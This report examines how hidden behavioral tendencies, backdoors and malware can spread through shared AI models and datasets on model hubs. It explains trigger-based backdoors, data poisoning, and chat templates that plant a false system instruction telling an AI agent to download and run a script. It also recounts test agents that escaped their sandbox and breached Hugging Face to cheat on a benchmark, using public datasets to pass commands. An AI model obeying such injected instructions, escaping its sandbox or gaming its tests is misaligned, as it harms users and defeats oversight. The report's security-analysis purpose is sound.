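# Hidden behavioral tendencies in shared AI models and datasets

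## Model hubs, derived models and synthetic data

A model hub is a public website where anyone can upload and download AI models and datasets for training them. Few developers who build on language models train one from scratch, since that takes a great deal of data and computing power. Instead, they adjust a model that somebody else has published, and they often publish the result, which other people then adjust in turn. A file can therefore shape a product several steps removed from the person who made the file, which raises the security question of whether a tendency planted in one shared file can reach many systems whose makers never see it. The answer depends on how widely people reuse such files and on what survives when they change them.

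### Hubs and their size

The company Hugging Face owns the best-known hub. Its basic unit is the repository, which Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes as a version-controlled folder that can hold any kind of file. A model's repository may contain the model itself, settings, program code and a "model card", a text file describing the model and its intended uses. The repository keeps a history of its changes, but its name stays the same when the owner replaces a file, so the name alone does not identify which version of a model a developer used in a product. The course notes *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026) therefore ask publishers of model add-ons to state the exact revision each add-on belongs to.

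The Hub has grown quickly. In its spring review of open-source activity, Hugging Face (2026) reported that the Hub had over 2 million public models, over half a million public datasets and 13 million users in 2025. By September 2026, it had more than 3 million models and 18 million users, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* by the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia (Huang, 2026). Huang also put the number of datasets at 500,000, but that figure was already out of date. The Hub had reached a million datasets in May, according to AI World's *Hugging Face reaches 1 million datasets on their platform* (2026), and a later count on Hugging Face's site was 1,059,710.

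Repository counts don't measure use or show how the files relate to one another. In *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*, Stalnaker (2025) mined 760,460 models and 175,000 datasets from the site and treated them as a supply chain. Stalnaker started from the premise that little is known about the relationships that produce these models, although those relationships matter for security.

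Nvidia agreed on September 3, 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. The purchase has not closed, but EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on December 4 that the companies still aim to complete it in the first half of 2027 if regulators allow it. Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026) relayed that the US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI". The department is concerned about competition, but the same concentration also matters for security because one company's rules on uploading and scanning apply to a large share of the files developers exchange. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has promised that the platform will stay open to every model builder, so strangers would presumably continue uploading to it.

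### Models made from other models

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it does this. In training, a program compares the model's predictions with real text, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that makes the real continuation more likely, and repeats this many times. No one chooses the individual numbers, and people cannot tell how the model will behave by reading them.

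A checkpoint is a saved set of a model's parameters. Hugging Face's *The Model Hub* presents the site as a place for members to store, find and share their checkpoints. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, unlike a model that customers can reach only through its developer's servers. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists data privacy, lower cost and the freedom to modify and audit the model among the reasons organizations choose open weights. Auditing is an advantage because the holder of the weights can run any test, but the holder must have some idea of what to test for.

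A derivative model is made from another model, called the base model. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* lists four kinds. OpenCSG, another hub, includes the same four in its *Model Tree*, which displays models as a family tree.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, usually to fit it to a task. It generally changes the base model's parameters only a little, so the model keeps most of what it learned. Fine-tuning therefore takes relatively little compute, but an unwanted tendency in the base model might also remain afterwards.

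An adapter achieves much the same thing with a far smaller file. The common type, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves each original table of parameters W untouched and adds a correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

Here B is a tall, narrow table and A a short, wide one, and training changes only these two. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the correction needs only 131,072, or 1/128 as many. The adapter does nothing without its base model. A publisher can also fold the correction into W and release the sum as one complete model.

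Merging combines two or more models into one, in the simplest case by taking a weighted average of their parameters. The merged model therefore has several parents. Because behavior does not change in proportion to the parameters, a parent with a weight of one tenth may have more or less than a tenth of the influence on the merged model's behavior.

Compression in this field mostly means quantization, which stores each parameter less precisely. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. The rounding changes every parameter slightly but is meant to leave the model's behavior nearly the same. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* advises publishers to put quantized copies, intended for people with limited computing power, in a separate repository. Often someone other than the model's developer makes the copy. Unsloth,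 for example, is a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-tune builds of other developers' models. Hugging Face's report on open models, as quoted by Constellation Research, names it as one of the largest sources of further derivatives.

Tracing a derived model back to its origins depends largely on its model card. The card has fields for the base model and the training datasets, which the uploader fills in, sometimes with the help of software. Hugging Face uses these fields to display the model's ancestry. They provide a partial record of provenance, which is where a model or dataset came from and how it was changed.

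### Data written by models

One model can pass training data to another, as well as parameters. Training data written by a model is called synthetic data. Developers use it because human-written examples are slow and expensive to collect, while a model can write a hundred thousand examples on request. The model that generates the data is the teacher, the model that trains on it is the student, and training a student to imitate a teacher is called distillation.

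In one form of distillation the student learns to match the full set of probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token. This requires access to those probabilities. The other form needs only the teacher's text. The student trains on it as on any other text, and the training minimizes the quantity

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens the teacher wrote and p is the probability the student gives to each of them after seeing the ones before. L falls as the student comes to find the teacher's writing more predictable, and nothing in the formula separates the teacher's skill at the task from its other habits. If the teacher recommends one brand more often than its rivals, the student lowers L by doing so as well.

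A careful developer can search the text for brand names and remove them, but that may not be enough. In what researchers call subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from data that does not mention the trait.

### An invented chain

Suppose a laboratory publishes an open-weight base model called Alder, which has a slight tendency to discourage customers from asking for refunds. Nobody who downloads it knows this. A university group uses Alder to generate 50,000 customer-service conversations, removes the garbled ones and uploads the rest as a dataset called Alder-Service. A hobbyist fine-tunes Birch, a smaller model from a different laboratory, on this dataset and publishes the result as Birch-Service. Someone else uploads a four-bit copy of Birch-Service that can run on a laptop. A bicycle retailer downloads this copy and uses it for the help chat on its website,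 where it shows the same slight tendency to discourage refund requests.

The retailer has never handled Alder, and the product contains none of Alder's parameters, because only text passed from Alder to Birch. The records may not help much in tracing Alder. A conscientious hobbyist would list Birch as the base model of Birch-Service and link the dataset, but a family tree that follows base models would lead back only to Birch. The retailer would have to trace the compressed copy to Birch-Service and then to the dataset, and would find Alder only if the university group had named its teacher.

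The tendency could also disappear at any of these steps. The university group might happen to delete the conversations that show it, the hobbyist might mix in so much other data that it fades, or the retailer might instruct the model to offer refunds freely. But each step can also branch. Suppose 20 people fine-tune a model on Alder-Service, each of their models has five compressed copies, and each copy ends up in three products. That makes 300 products. If the tendency has a 50% chance of surviving each of the three steps, it reaches about 38 products; if it has a 90% chance, it reaches about 219. These numbers are invented, like the models, but they show that estimating spread requires both the number of descendants and the tendency's chance of survival.

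### What a download can hide

Alder's habit is an example of a hidden disposition, which is a behavioral tendency that a model has learned and that its users have not been told about. A download from a hub can conceal two other things, and people tend to discuss all three together as "malicious models". They work differently, and a file scanner, a program that inspects files without running the model, has a very different chance of detecting each.

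A shared model can come with code that attacks the user's computer. Some older model file formats contain instructions for rebuilding the model, which the computer carries out when it opens the file. A repository can also include ordinary program files. Harmful code in either place can steal passwords or install other software before the model produces any output, and attackers have already used hubs to distribute such code. Scanners are best suited to this kind of threat because the instructions are in the file, so a scanner can list the operations they call for and compare them with known malware. Hugging Face lists malware scanning among the Hub's security features, though a scanner can still miss well-disguised code. Newer formats that hold only numbers and labels remove much of the problem.

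Instructions can also sit in the chat template, a small script shipped with a model that formats each conversation before the model reads it, for example by marking where the user's turn begins. A template can also add its own text, sometimes only under certain conditions. Someone who adds a sentence telling the model to discourage refunds changes the product's behavior without changing the model's parameters, and restoring the original template removes the effect. Because the template is readable text, a scanner can in principle detect such changes by comparing it with the base model's template. Deciding whether a change is harmful is harder, since many legitimate templates also add standing instructions. *Model Publishing & Model Cards* counts the exact chat template among the critical documentation for an adapter, and this comparison can't be made without it.

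A learned disposition has no such location. It lies in the combined effect of many parameters, each with an unremarkable value, in a file with the same format and size as a harmless one. A scanner can detect that the parameters differ from those of the base model, but every fine-tune changes them, and the comparison does not show how the changes affect behavior. Although the parameters completely determine the behavior, finding the disposition requires tests that run the model on many inputs or study its internal activity as it runs. A clean malware report on the retailer's compressed copy would be accurate, but it would not show how the model handles refunds.

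### Planted or inherited, constant or triggered

The story so far doesn't settle whether anyone intended Alder's behavior. The laboratory might have planted the tendency by training for it directly or by data poisoning, which is altering training data to change what a model learns. Alder might equally have learned it from years of real customer-service transcripts in which staff discouraged refunds. The parameters could be the same in both cases, so testing the model can reveal the tendency but not whether anyone intended it. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as training records or the history of the account that uploaded the file. A tendency can also be planted deliberately and then spread by accident. If the laboratory planted this one, the university group and the hobbyist still passed it on unintentionally.

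Whether a tendency was planted or accidental still matters for defense, because someone who plants one can choose a behavior that the usual tests do not cover.

Such a person can also make the behavior conditional. A constant tendency appears in some fraction of all conversations on its subject. A backdoor is planted behavior that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. Suppose an ordinary model discourages refunds in 10 percent of relevant conversations and a tampered one does so in 15 percent. A tester who thinks to check refunds has a good chance of detecting the difference with standard statistics and about 700 relevant conversations from each model. Suppose instead that the tampered model behaves normally except after a trigger that appears in one conversation in a million. A tester who runs 10,000 random conversations has a 99 percent chance of never encountering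 it. Running more conversations raises the chance of finding the trigger only slowly, while the person who planted the backdoor already knows it and can use it at will.

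## How often models and datasets are reused, and how well their origins are recorded

The branching in the Alder example is imaginary, but researchers can count real branches from Hugging Face's records where uploaders have named a model's parent. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of all 1.86 million models then on the site. They identified parents from the models' base-model tags and linked the models into family trees.

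### Family trees

To measure how closely models in the same family resemble one another, Laufer and colleagues kept only fine-tunes. They excluded adapters and compressed copies because these seldom have descendants, and merged models because a model with several parents does not fit in a tree. This left 191,072 pairs of a parent and its fine-tuned child. Of these children, 40,922 have a grandparent and 10,965 have a great-grandparent, so nearly four in five are one step from the top of their tree.

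The trees are much wider than they are deep. The data contain 119.8 million pairs of fine-tunes with the same parent, or about 1,250 siblings per fine-tune on average. A small number of very popular parents must account for most of those pairs. But when the researchers added merged models back and followed only the first parent listed for each, they found some lines of nearly 40 generations.

One of their examples is IBM's language model Granite 3.1, which had 146 derivatives. Five fine-tunes and 13 compressed copies were made directly from IBM's model. The other 128 derivatives all descend from two of those fine-tunes, whose publishers had not trained a base model.

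The method can miss a common source even when every uploader fills in the tag correctly. Developers often release a model in several sizes, which may share much of their training data, but the method treats each size as the top of its own tree.

Since 2025, developers have increasingly built on a single model family, Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 prominent language models and counted their derivatives by the same tag, excluding derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies merely converted to run on personal computers. Qwen models were the base for 1% of new fine-tunes and adaptations in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. Meta's share, previously the largest, fell from a peak of 44% to 11%.

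Counts of Qwen derivatives vary by source. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 in March 2026, or over 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. By August its figure was 151,448, with 180 to 210 more appearing each day, according to a passage that Constellation Research quotes. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in a statement that Fortune (2026) reported. Alibaba also runs its own hub, ModelScope, which may explain part of the gap.

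Even the lower figures are a poor measure of one file's reach, because Qwen includes many base models. A table of derivatives on Hugging Face divides 134,553 Qwen derivatives among 271 base models, an average of about 500 each. Tampering with a single Qwen checkpoint could affect only that checkpoint's descendants. The table also shows that 94,320 of the derivatives, or 70%, are adapters. An adapter leaves the base model's parameters unchanged, so it might disturb an existing tendency less than full fine-tuning would, but experiments on whether tendencies survive further training would have to test that.

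### Who downloads what

A model with many descendants may still have few users, and most models on the Hub are rarely downloaded. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analyzed Hugging Face's internal download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads. The remaining 851,000 of the 1.88 million models accounted for 97.6% of all downloads.

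They then took the 200 most downloaded models of each week. Over 265 weeks this produced a list of 2,875 models, about 0.15% of the Hub, which together received 49.6% of all downloads. (The spring review by Hugging Face gives the same percentage for "the top 200 most downloaded models", apparently mistaking the weekly selection for the whole list.)

Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators to work out what each of these 2,875 models came from by reading the model cards, papers and code instead of relying on tags. Fine-tunes on labeled examples received 21% of the downloads, models given further general training received 16%, and compressed copies received 4%. Overall, 7% of downloads went to models at least two derivations away from an original. Popular derivatives are mostly close to their source, as are the fine-tunes in the family trees.

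Downloads remained extremely concentrated in 2026. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports 2,669,509 public models on February 28, and the analyst firm theCUBE Research reports 2.96 million in August. TheCUBE also reports that 1.5% of repositories received 99.2% of downloads, while 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. That would mean only about 430,000 models had at least 200 downloads, roughly half as many as Longpre and colleagues found a year earlier, so the two sources must define downloads or models differently. On either count, a model uploaded by an unknown person is likely to have very few users.

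Accounts that repackage other people's models are an important exception. In the year to August 2025, three of them, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, received over 22% of downloads of models less than a year old. They mostly convert models into formats that run more efficiently, so people who choose a model because they trust its developer may be running a file from someone else.

### Why downloads do not count users

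Lambert and Brand count any request to the server that holds a model as a download, whether a person or a program makes it. Automated tests can download the same model thousands of times. For example, vLLM, software for running language models, downloads a small model called OPT-125M whenever its test suite runs, although hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. To reduce this effect, Longpre and colleagues repeated much of their analysis using only downloads from each model's first year.

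Download counts can also understate how much a model is used, and this error is harder to correct than overcounting. A company can download a model once, keep it on its own servers and use it to answer millions of customers. Cloud services do the same for their clients.

The American companies Airbnb, DoorDash (a delivery company) and Anysphere (which makes the coding tool Cursor) all use Chinese open-weight models. In an investigation by their Republican chairmen, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party obtained documents and briefings from all three companies for a November 2026 report. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarizes the uses described in the report as customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory.

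According to Bot Mutiny's account of the report in *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb's assistant runs on customized Qwen models and handles roughly 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day. A deployment of that size could appear on the Hub as a single download. It might also leave no commercial record, since Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid a Chinese developer or kept a contract with one.

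The chairmen's first finding is that such models are already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use is hard to track. Evidence from three companies can't establish how widely the models are used, and the committees call the companies "illustrative, not exhaustive". The chairmen are also advocating a position. They announced the work in the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) under a headline that accuses China of trying to get American companies addicted to its models. But the three firms' own documents are better evidence of use than any download count, and they show large companies using open-weight models in public-facing products.

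Some researchers look instead at OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models and records how much text each one processes. In January 2026, DeepSeek ranked first among developers of open models on OpenRouter, with 31.1% of the text, and Xiaomi second with 27.2%, although Alibaba's Qwen models were far ahead in downloads. The data cover only the ten most used open models each month, so they undercount developers like Alibaba that have many small models. Longpre and colleagues considered OpenRouter data too limited and skewed to use, whereas Lambert and Brand found that they broadly support the trends in downloads. The data may well be good enough for comparing countries, but they cannot show how many people would encounter a tendency in a particular checkpoint.

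### Missing and thinning records

The family trees include only the parents that uploaders declare. Laufer and colleagues found that 67% of models had a model card. Almost all models that belonged to a family had one, but this is partly circular, because uploaders normally name the parent in the card.

A parent model's card is also, on average, about twice as long as its child's, and around 30% of derivative models have cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated". In about 15% of the 320,065 parent-child pairs that the researchers could compare, the child had a different license from its parent. The drift was mostly toward more permissive licenses, sometimes against the terms of the original. If uploaders do not reliably pass on a license, which is a legal condition of using the model, they are unlikely to pass on a note about odd behavior.

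Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, tried to fill in some of the missing metadata. In their sample of 317,133 language models, more than half of the entries for license and derivation method were empty. However, every model that runs in Hugging Face's standard software needs a configuration file, whose settings tend to change in characteristic ways when someone fine-tunes or compresses the model. The team trained classifiers to predict the missing entries from the names of these settings and the repository's tags.

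Adding the predictions raised the number of chains with a traceable method of derivation from 31,795 to 131,788, about fourfold. (The abstract describes this as an expansion of 75.9%, but that figure is the share of the final total that had been missing.) Fine-tuning was heavily under-reported. The classifiers predict how a model was made but do not identify a parent that the uploader never named, so a model renamed and uploaded without a base-model tag would remain outside its family tree.

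### Data leave a fainter trail

Passing text from one model to another leaves less of a record than passing on parameters. Annotators for Longpre and colleagues counted a model as derived only if it started from another model's parameters, and the trees of Laufer and colleagues connect models only through fine-tuning, adapters, compression and merging. Under these criteria, neither study would have connected Birch-Service with Alder.

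The dataset field on model cards does not make up for this. In the records Laufer and colleagues collected, the most common entry was "imagefolder", a label for a folder of images that doesn't identify a specific dataset.

Dataset counts are not much help either. The Hub grew from 711,000 datasets to a million between January and August 2026, according to theCUBE Research, but many of them have nothing to do with language. Hugging Face reports that robotics was the largest category in 2025, with 26,991 datasets, while text generation had only around 5,000.

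Longpre and colleagues' study comes closest, among these studies, to an audit of documentation. Their annotators checked whether the developers of each popular model had named its training datasets and whether those datasets were public. In 2022, models that met both conditions received 79.3% of downloads. By 2025 their share had fallen to about 39%, and models with no information about their training data received 43.1%.

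Disclosure is probably worse than these percentages suggest. For a derivative, the annotators considered only the data that its maker had added, so a fine-tune could earn the best grade even if nobody knew what data its base model was trained on. They also did not ask who or what had written the data. Birch-Service would count as fully disclosed once the hobbyist linked to Alder-Service, whether or not the university group had named Alder as the teacher. Neither this study nor the family-tree study measured how often synthetic datasets name their teacher or ranked those datasets by reuse, so neither shows how many models are downstream of any one teacher's text.

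A teacher can also be a closed model, which outsiders can use only through its developer's servers. Customers can save its answers and any reasoning it displays, then train another model on them. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee write that federal investigations found major Chinese developers doing this on a large scale, using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of leading American models. Part of the committees' evidence is classified, so outsiders cannot fully check it.

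If the finding is right, some of the most widely reused open-weight models were trained using American teacher models that aren't listed in any family tree. The chairmen are concerned with the transfer of capabilities. Counting derivatives cannot show whether other behavioral tendencies also transferred from the teacher models.

### Uncensored models

Models altered to stop refusing dangerous requests have spread openly on the Hub. Most developers train their chat models to refuse such requests, but some users want versions that do not. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that the Hub held more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026. "Abliteration" builds on a 2024 discovery by Andrew Arditi and colleagues that a small part of a model's internals can determine whether it refuses. Heretic is a tool that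 removes this kind of safety training.

Once one person has altered a model, others can download the altered checkpoint, compress or fine-tune it, and publish the result without repeating the alteration. Stokel-Walker similarly argues that although a determined criminal could remove a model's safeguards without help, offering the finished model to everyone is very different.

The count is a limited measure of spread. It covers about 0.2% of the Hub, does not separate copies from independent alterations, and leaves out models whose makers did not use the tags. More importantly, publishers of uncensored models advertise the change because users want it. A hidden disposition has no tag and no such demand, so it would have to spread through models that people wanted for other reasons. A search by tag would not find these models, however many there were.

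Labels also matter to the Hub's moderators. In October 2026 Hugging Face removed an abliterated model whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations, but left up other unrestricted models from the same account. The company did not answer questions about why it had removed that model and not others.

### From reach to infection

The chairmen's foreword describes a model that someone downloads once, adapts, renames and passes into other products, "each carrying the original model's training and behavior". The measurements support the description of reuse. A popular checkpoint can have hundreds or thousands of recorded descendants and probably has others that nobody has recorded, and a single download can serve very large numbers of people. But family trees contain no evidence on whether descendants keep the original's behavior. The "traits" that Laufer and colleagues traced from parent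 to child were licenses, languages and tasks, all taken from the models' documentation.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose a base model has a hidden tendency, and each round of fine-tuning preserves it with probability s. If the model's descendants fall into generations in the same proportions as the fine-tunes in the 2025 data, the share of them with the tendency is about

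0.79s + 0.16s² + 0.06s³

where the last term treats every later generation as the third. If s is 0.9, the tendency reaches 88% of the descendants. If s is 0.5 it reaches 44%, and if s is 0.1 only 8%. The family tree is identical in all three cases. Because the first term is by far the largest, what matters most is whether a tendency survives one round of fine-tuning, and much less whether it could survive ten.

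Even a descendant that keeps the tendency may do no harm. Its users might never raise the subject on which it misbehaves, or the company that deploys it might have pinned a version of the file from before anyone tampered with it. The uncertainty is greater for tendencies that pass through generated text, because the records do not show how many descendants there are, so nobody can multiply that number by a survival rate.

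## Reported attacks through model and dataset hubs

Incident reports describe what attackers have done with hubs so far, how many downloads they got and who caught them, but not how often hidden tendencies survive. In nearly every published case, the attacker used a model or dataset to try to run a program on somebody else's computer. Most of the reports come from companies that sell protection against such attacks, so the case details deserve more trust than the headlines.

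### The first finds

JFrog, which sells tools for storing and checking software, flagged around 100 suspicious models on Hugging Face in 2024. About 95% of them used PyTorch, a popular library for building models, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*. Older PyTorch files use pickle, a format that can carry harmful instructions. Around one in five of the flagged models opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an outsider can type commands on the user's machine. JFrog noted that other security researchers may have uploaded some of the models, so the total is not a count of criminal attacks.

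In February 2025 ReversingLabs, another security company, reported two malicious models that had got past Hugging Face's scanner, and so called the technique "nullifAI". These models also opened a reverse shell on infected systems, according to heise online's *Hugging Face: Malicious ML models uncovered on development platform*.

The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) also applies the name to the technique behind JFrog's 100 models, which JFrog had found a year before the name existed. It also reports that the scanning company Protect AI found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. These are scanner warnings, most of which may not be attacks. The article itself credits JFrog's newer scanner with eliminating 96% of false positives.

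Rapid7 also found attackers using pickle-based model files on Hugging Face to install remote access trojans, programs that let an outsider control a computer.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a different route in 2025. Software usually finds a model on the Hub by its account name and model name. If the owner deletes the account, someone else can register the same name and upload another model, and any software that still uses the old address will fetch the new file. Unit 42 demonstrated this in a test against model catalogs run by Google and Microsoft. The researchers planted a reverse shell, but the same method would work just as well for altered parameters.

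### Impostor models

On May 7, 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in a repository posing as OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), its publisher had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word but added an instruction to run one of the files. On Windows, that file downloaded an infostealer, a program that steals saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

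The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two formats that look automatically generated, such as a first and last name followed by three digits. HiddenLayer doesn't report how many computers were infected, so the case is better evidence of how easily an attacker can fake popularity than of how many people an attack can reach.

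Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found nearly the same program in six repositories that a different account had uploaded on April 24. Several used the names of well-known model families, including Qwen and DeepSeek.

An attacker also used Qwen's name as a disguise in a campaign that the company Pluto Security reported in October. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026) summarizes the findings. Starting in September, seven accounts published 31 malicious repositories labeled as small test versions of Qwen2, an older Qwen model. The attacker wanted servers with graphics processors, which can mine cryptocurrency. The malicious code ran before any model loaded, but only if the server's owner had switched on a setting that lets a model's own program files run.

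Together the repositories had over 32,000 downloads. One, which contained no model, accounted for 28,412 of them. Pluto Security warns that a download does not necessarily mean an infected server, and automated tests may well have inflated the count for a supposed test model. But there is independent evidence that the program ran. The attacker's main wallet received roughly $5,000 in cryptocurrency, and the researchers watched nine machines, apparently in one cluster, start mining at the same moment. The mining stopped about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed.

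Pluto Security found the first wave through backup files that the attacker had accidentally left in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope then removed the linked accounts, but another 19 repositories appeared within days. The Protect AI and JFrog scanners that check files on Hugging Face had missed the most popular repository. By October 31, when Antipov wrote, Hugging Face had blocked that repository, but a copy was still available under another account.

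*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes an earlier fake Qwen2, from March, that was downloaded 108 times in three days before Hugging Face removed it. Instead of parameters, it contained a 10.2-kilobyte file, whereas even a small language model takes up hundreds of megabytes. No scanner had flagged it, but anyone who checked the file size or tried to use the model would have known something was wrong.

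### An AI agent as the attacker

On November 24, 2026, a new account published a fake Llama model whose files contained a program for stealing credentials. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested it. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the agent was ARTEX, an offensive hacking tool, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog has not identified the person directing the agent.

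Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine and posted the agent's access key and database password to Hugging Face, where JFrog found them. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second fake model. It also had no parameters, and Hugging Face showed no warning on it.

Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. Only two were fake models; nine were malformed test uploads, and the other two were meant to store stolen data. JFrog found no sign that any real victim's data had arrived. The attack failed, but an agent needed only a few hours to learn from a first attempt and produce a second that drew no warning.

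### The July 2026 breach

Another group of AI agents had already used a malicious dataset to enter Hugging Face's own systems. OpenAI was using these agents to test how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026 describes how the agents broke out of the test environment from July 8 onward and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might host the answers to their test, a benchmark called ExploitGym, and went looking for them.

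On July 10 one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users exposed in a public dataset and confirmed that those accounts could write to the Hub. The next day an agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers return private files when they processed it, including credentials for the company's production systems. Agents used a second flaw in dataset processing to run their own commands on 41 of the machines that process datasets. They took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) likewise traces the intrusion to two points of entry.

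This dataset carried an attack on the software that read it, as a malicious pickle file does. It was not data poisoning, because nobody trained a model on the dataset.

The agents also used the Hub to pass messages and store files. The compromised machines collected their commands from a public dataset and uploaded the results to it. HiddenLayer came across two public repositories that the agents had used for storage. *Dead Drops in Public* (HiddenLayer, 2026) reports that HiddenLayer's software retrieved 510 of the 544 objects in them. The objects included a live cloud credential that any visitor could have copied.

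Hugging Face detected the intrusion partly through its own AI monitoring and announced it on July 16, without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the stolen credentials and informed law enforcement. Staff first tried to analyze the attack logs with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Staff then used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead.

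OpenAI connected the breach to its own tests only on July 20. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool had flagged the agents' activity on June 27, but the on-call staff decided the test could continue.

In its disclosure, Hugging Face reported "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (small web applications that the site hosts). The company also checked its published software packages and found them clean.

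*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* correctly notes that a finding that no unauthorized package shipped does not mean that nobody had write access. OpenAI's report shows that the agents modified a private Hugging Face code repository and proposed a change to the company's software, although nobody merged the change and it never reached production. They held credentials for 14 users' accounts. They also wrote to public datasets, but OpenAI says they used those for storage and as a channel for commands.

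The agents' apparent aim makes tampering less likely. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of their actions between July 9 and 13, and both companies concluded that the agents were trying to cheat on the benchmark. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". HiddenLayer is more cautious, having found tools that went well beyond a search for answers, including a change to a packaged software environment whose purpose it could not determine. Much of what it recovered was encrypted.

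Hugging Face's finding is probably right, but it concerns intruders who had no apparent reason to alter a model. Someone who wanted to alter a popular checkpoint might use the same access to do so.

### Five models with altered chat templates

In the cases closest to a hidden behavioral tendency, attackers changed the output of working models. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26, 2026 and found these cases, five malicious models from two accounts. The publishers advertised all five as uncensored. The models used GGUF, a format that packs a model's parameters, settings and chat template into one file for use on personal computers.

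An account called Mir2k uploaded two model files, on November 22 and 24. Each contained a Windows remote access trojan in a place that model-running software never reads, so the trojan did nothing and the model worked normally. The chat templates were clean until November 26, when the account replaced both with versions that told the model to begin every answer with a command. A user who ran the command would start the trojan, which could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle.

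Mir2k seems to have planned further uploads. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the account created 14 repositories on November 22, and 12 of them were empty placeholders named after models people expected other developers to release.

The second account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model. Each copy's template checked the user's message for a common phrase and, if it appeared, inserted a false system instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script. This backdoor is written entirely in readable text. It works only if the model obeys the instruction and the agent has permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its effect is unknown.

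Neither account needed to change any weights to do this. Düzgün's repair tool, gguf-radar, rebuilds a clean file by removing the hidden program and the malicious template while leaving the weights unchanged.

#### How many people the five models reached

The two Mir2k models had 1,488 and 458 downloads by November 27, and the three timdedid models had 482 between them, for a total of 2,428. Düzgün counts these downloads as victims in the article's title, but explains in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and concludes that the number of affected users must be equal or lower. The number could be higher, though, because one download can serve many machines and people can get the same file elsewhere.

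Most of the other uncertainty makes a lower number more likely. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before November 26 received the trojan without the template that prompts users to start it. Loading any of the five models was harmless by itself, because a person or an agent still had to run a command. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the number of infected computers is unknown. It could be very small.

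#### Whether Hugging Face removed them

Accounts of the removal differ mainly because they were written on different days. On November 27, Düzgün listed all five repositories as still online. On November 28, Faisal (2026) reported in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that Hugging Face had disabled all five for breaching its content policy. KIberblick confirmed this on November 29 by querying the site's API. ThreatRoundup called the models "still online" on December 2, but it was citing Düzgün's status for November 27.

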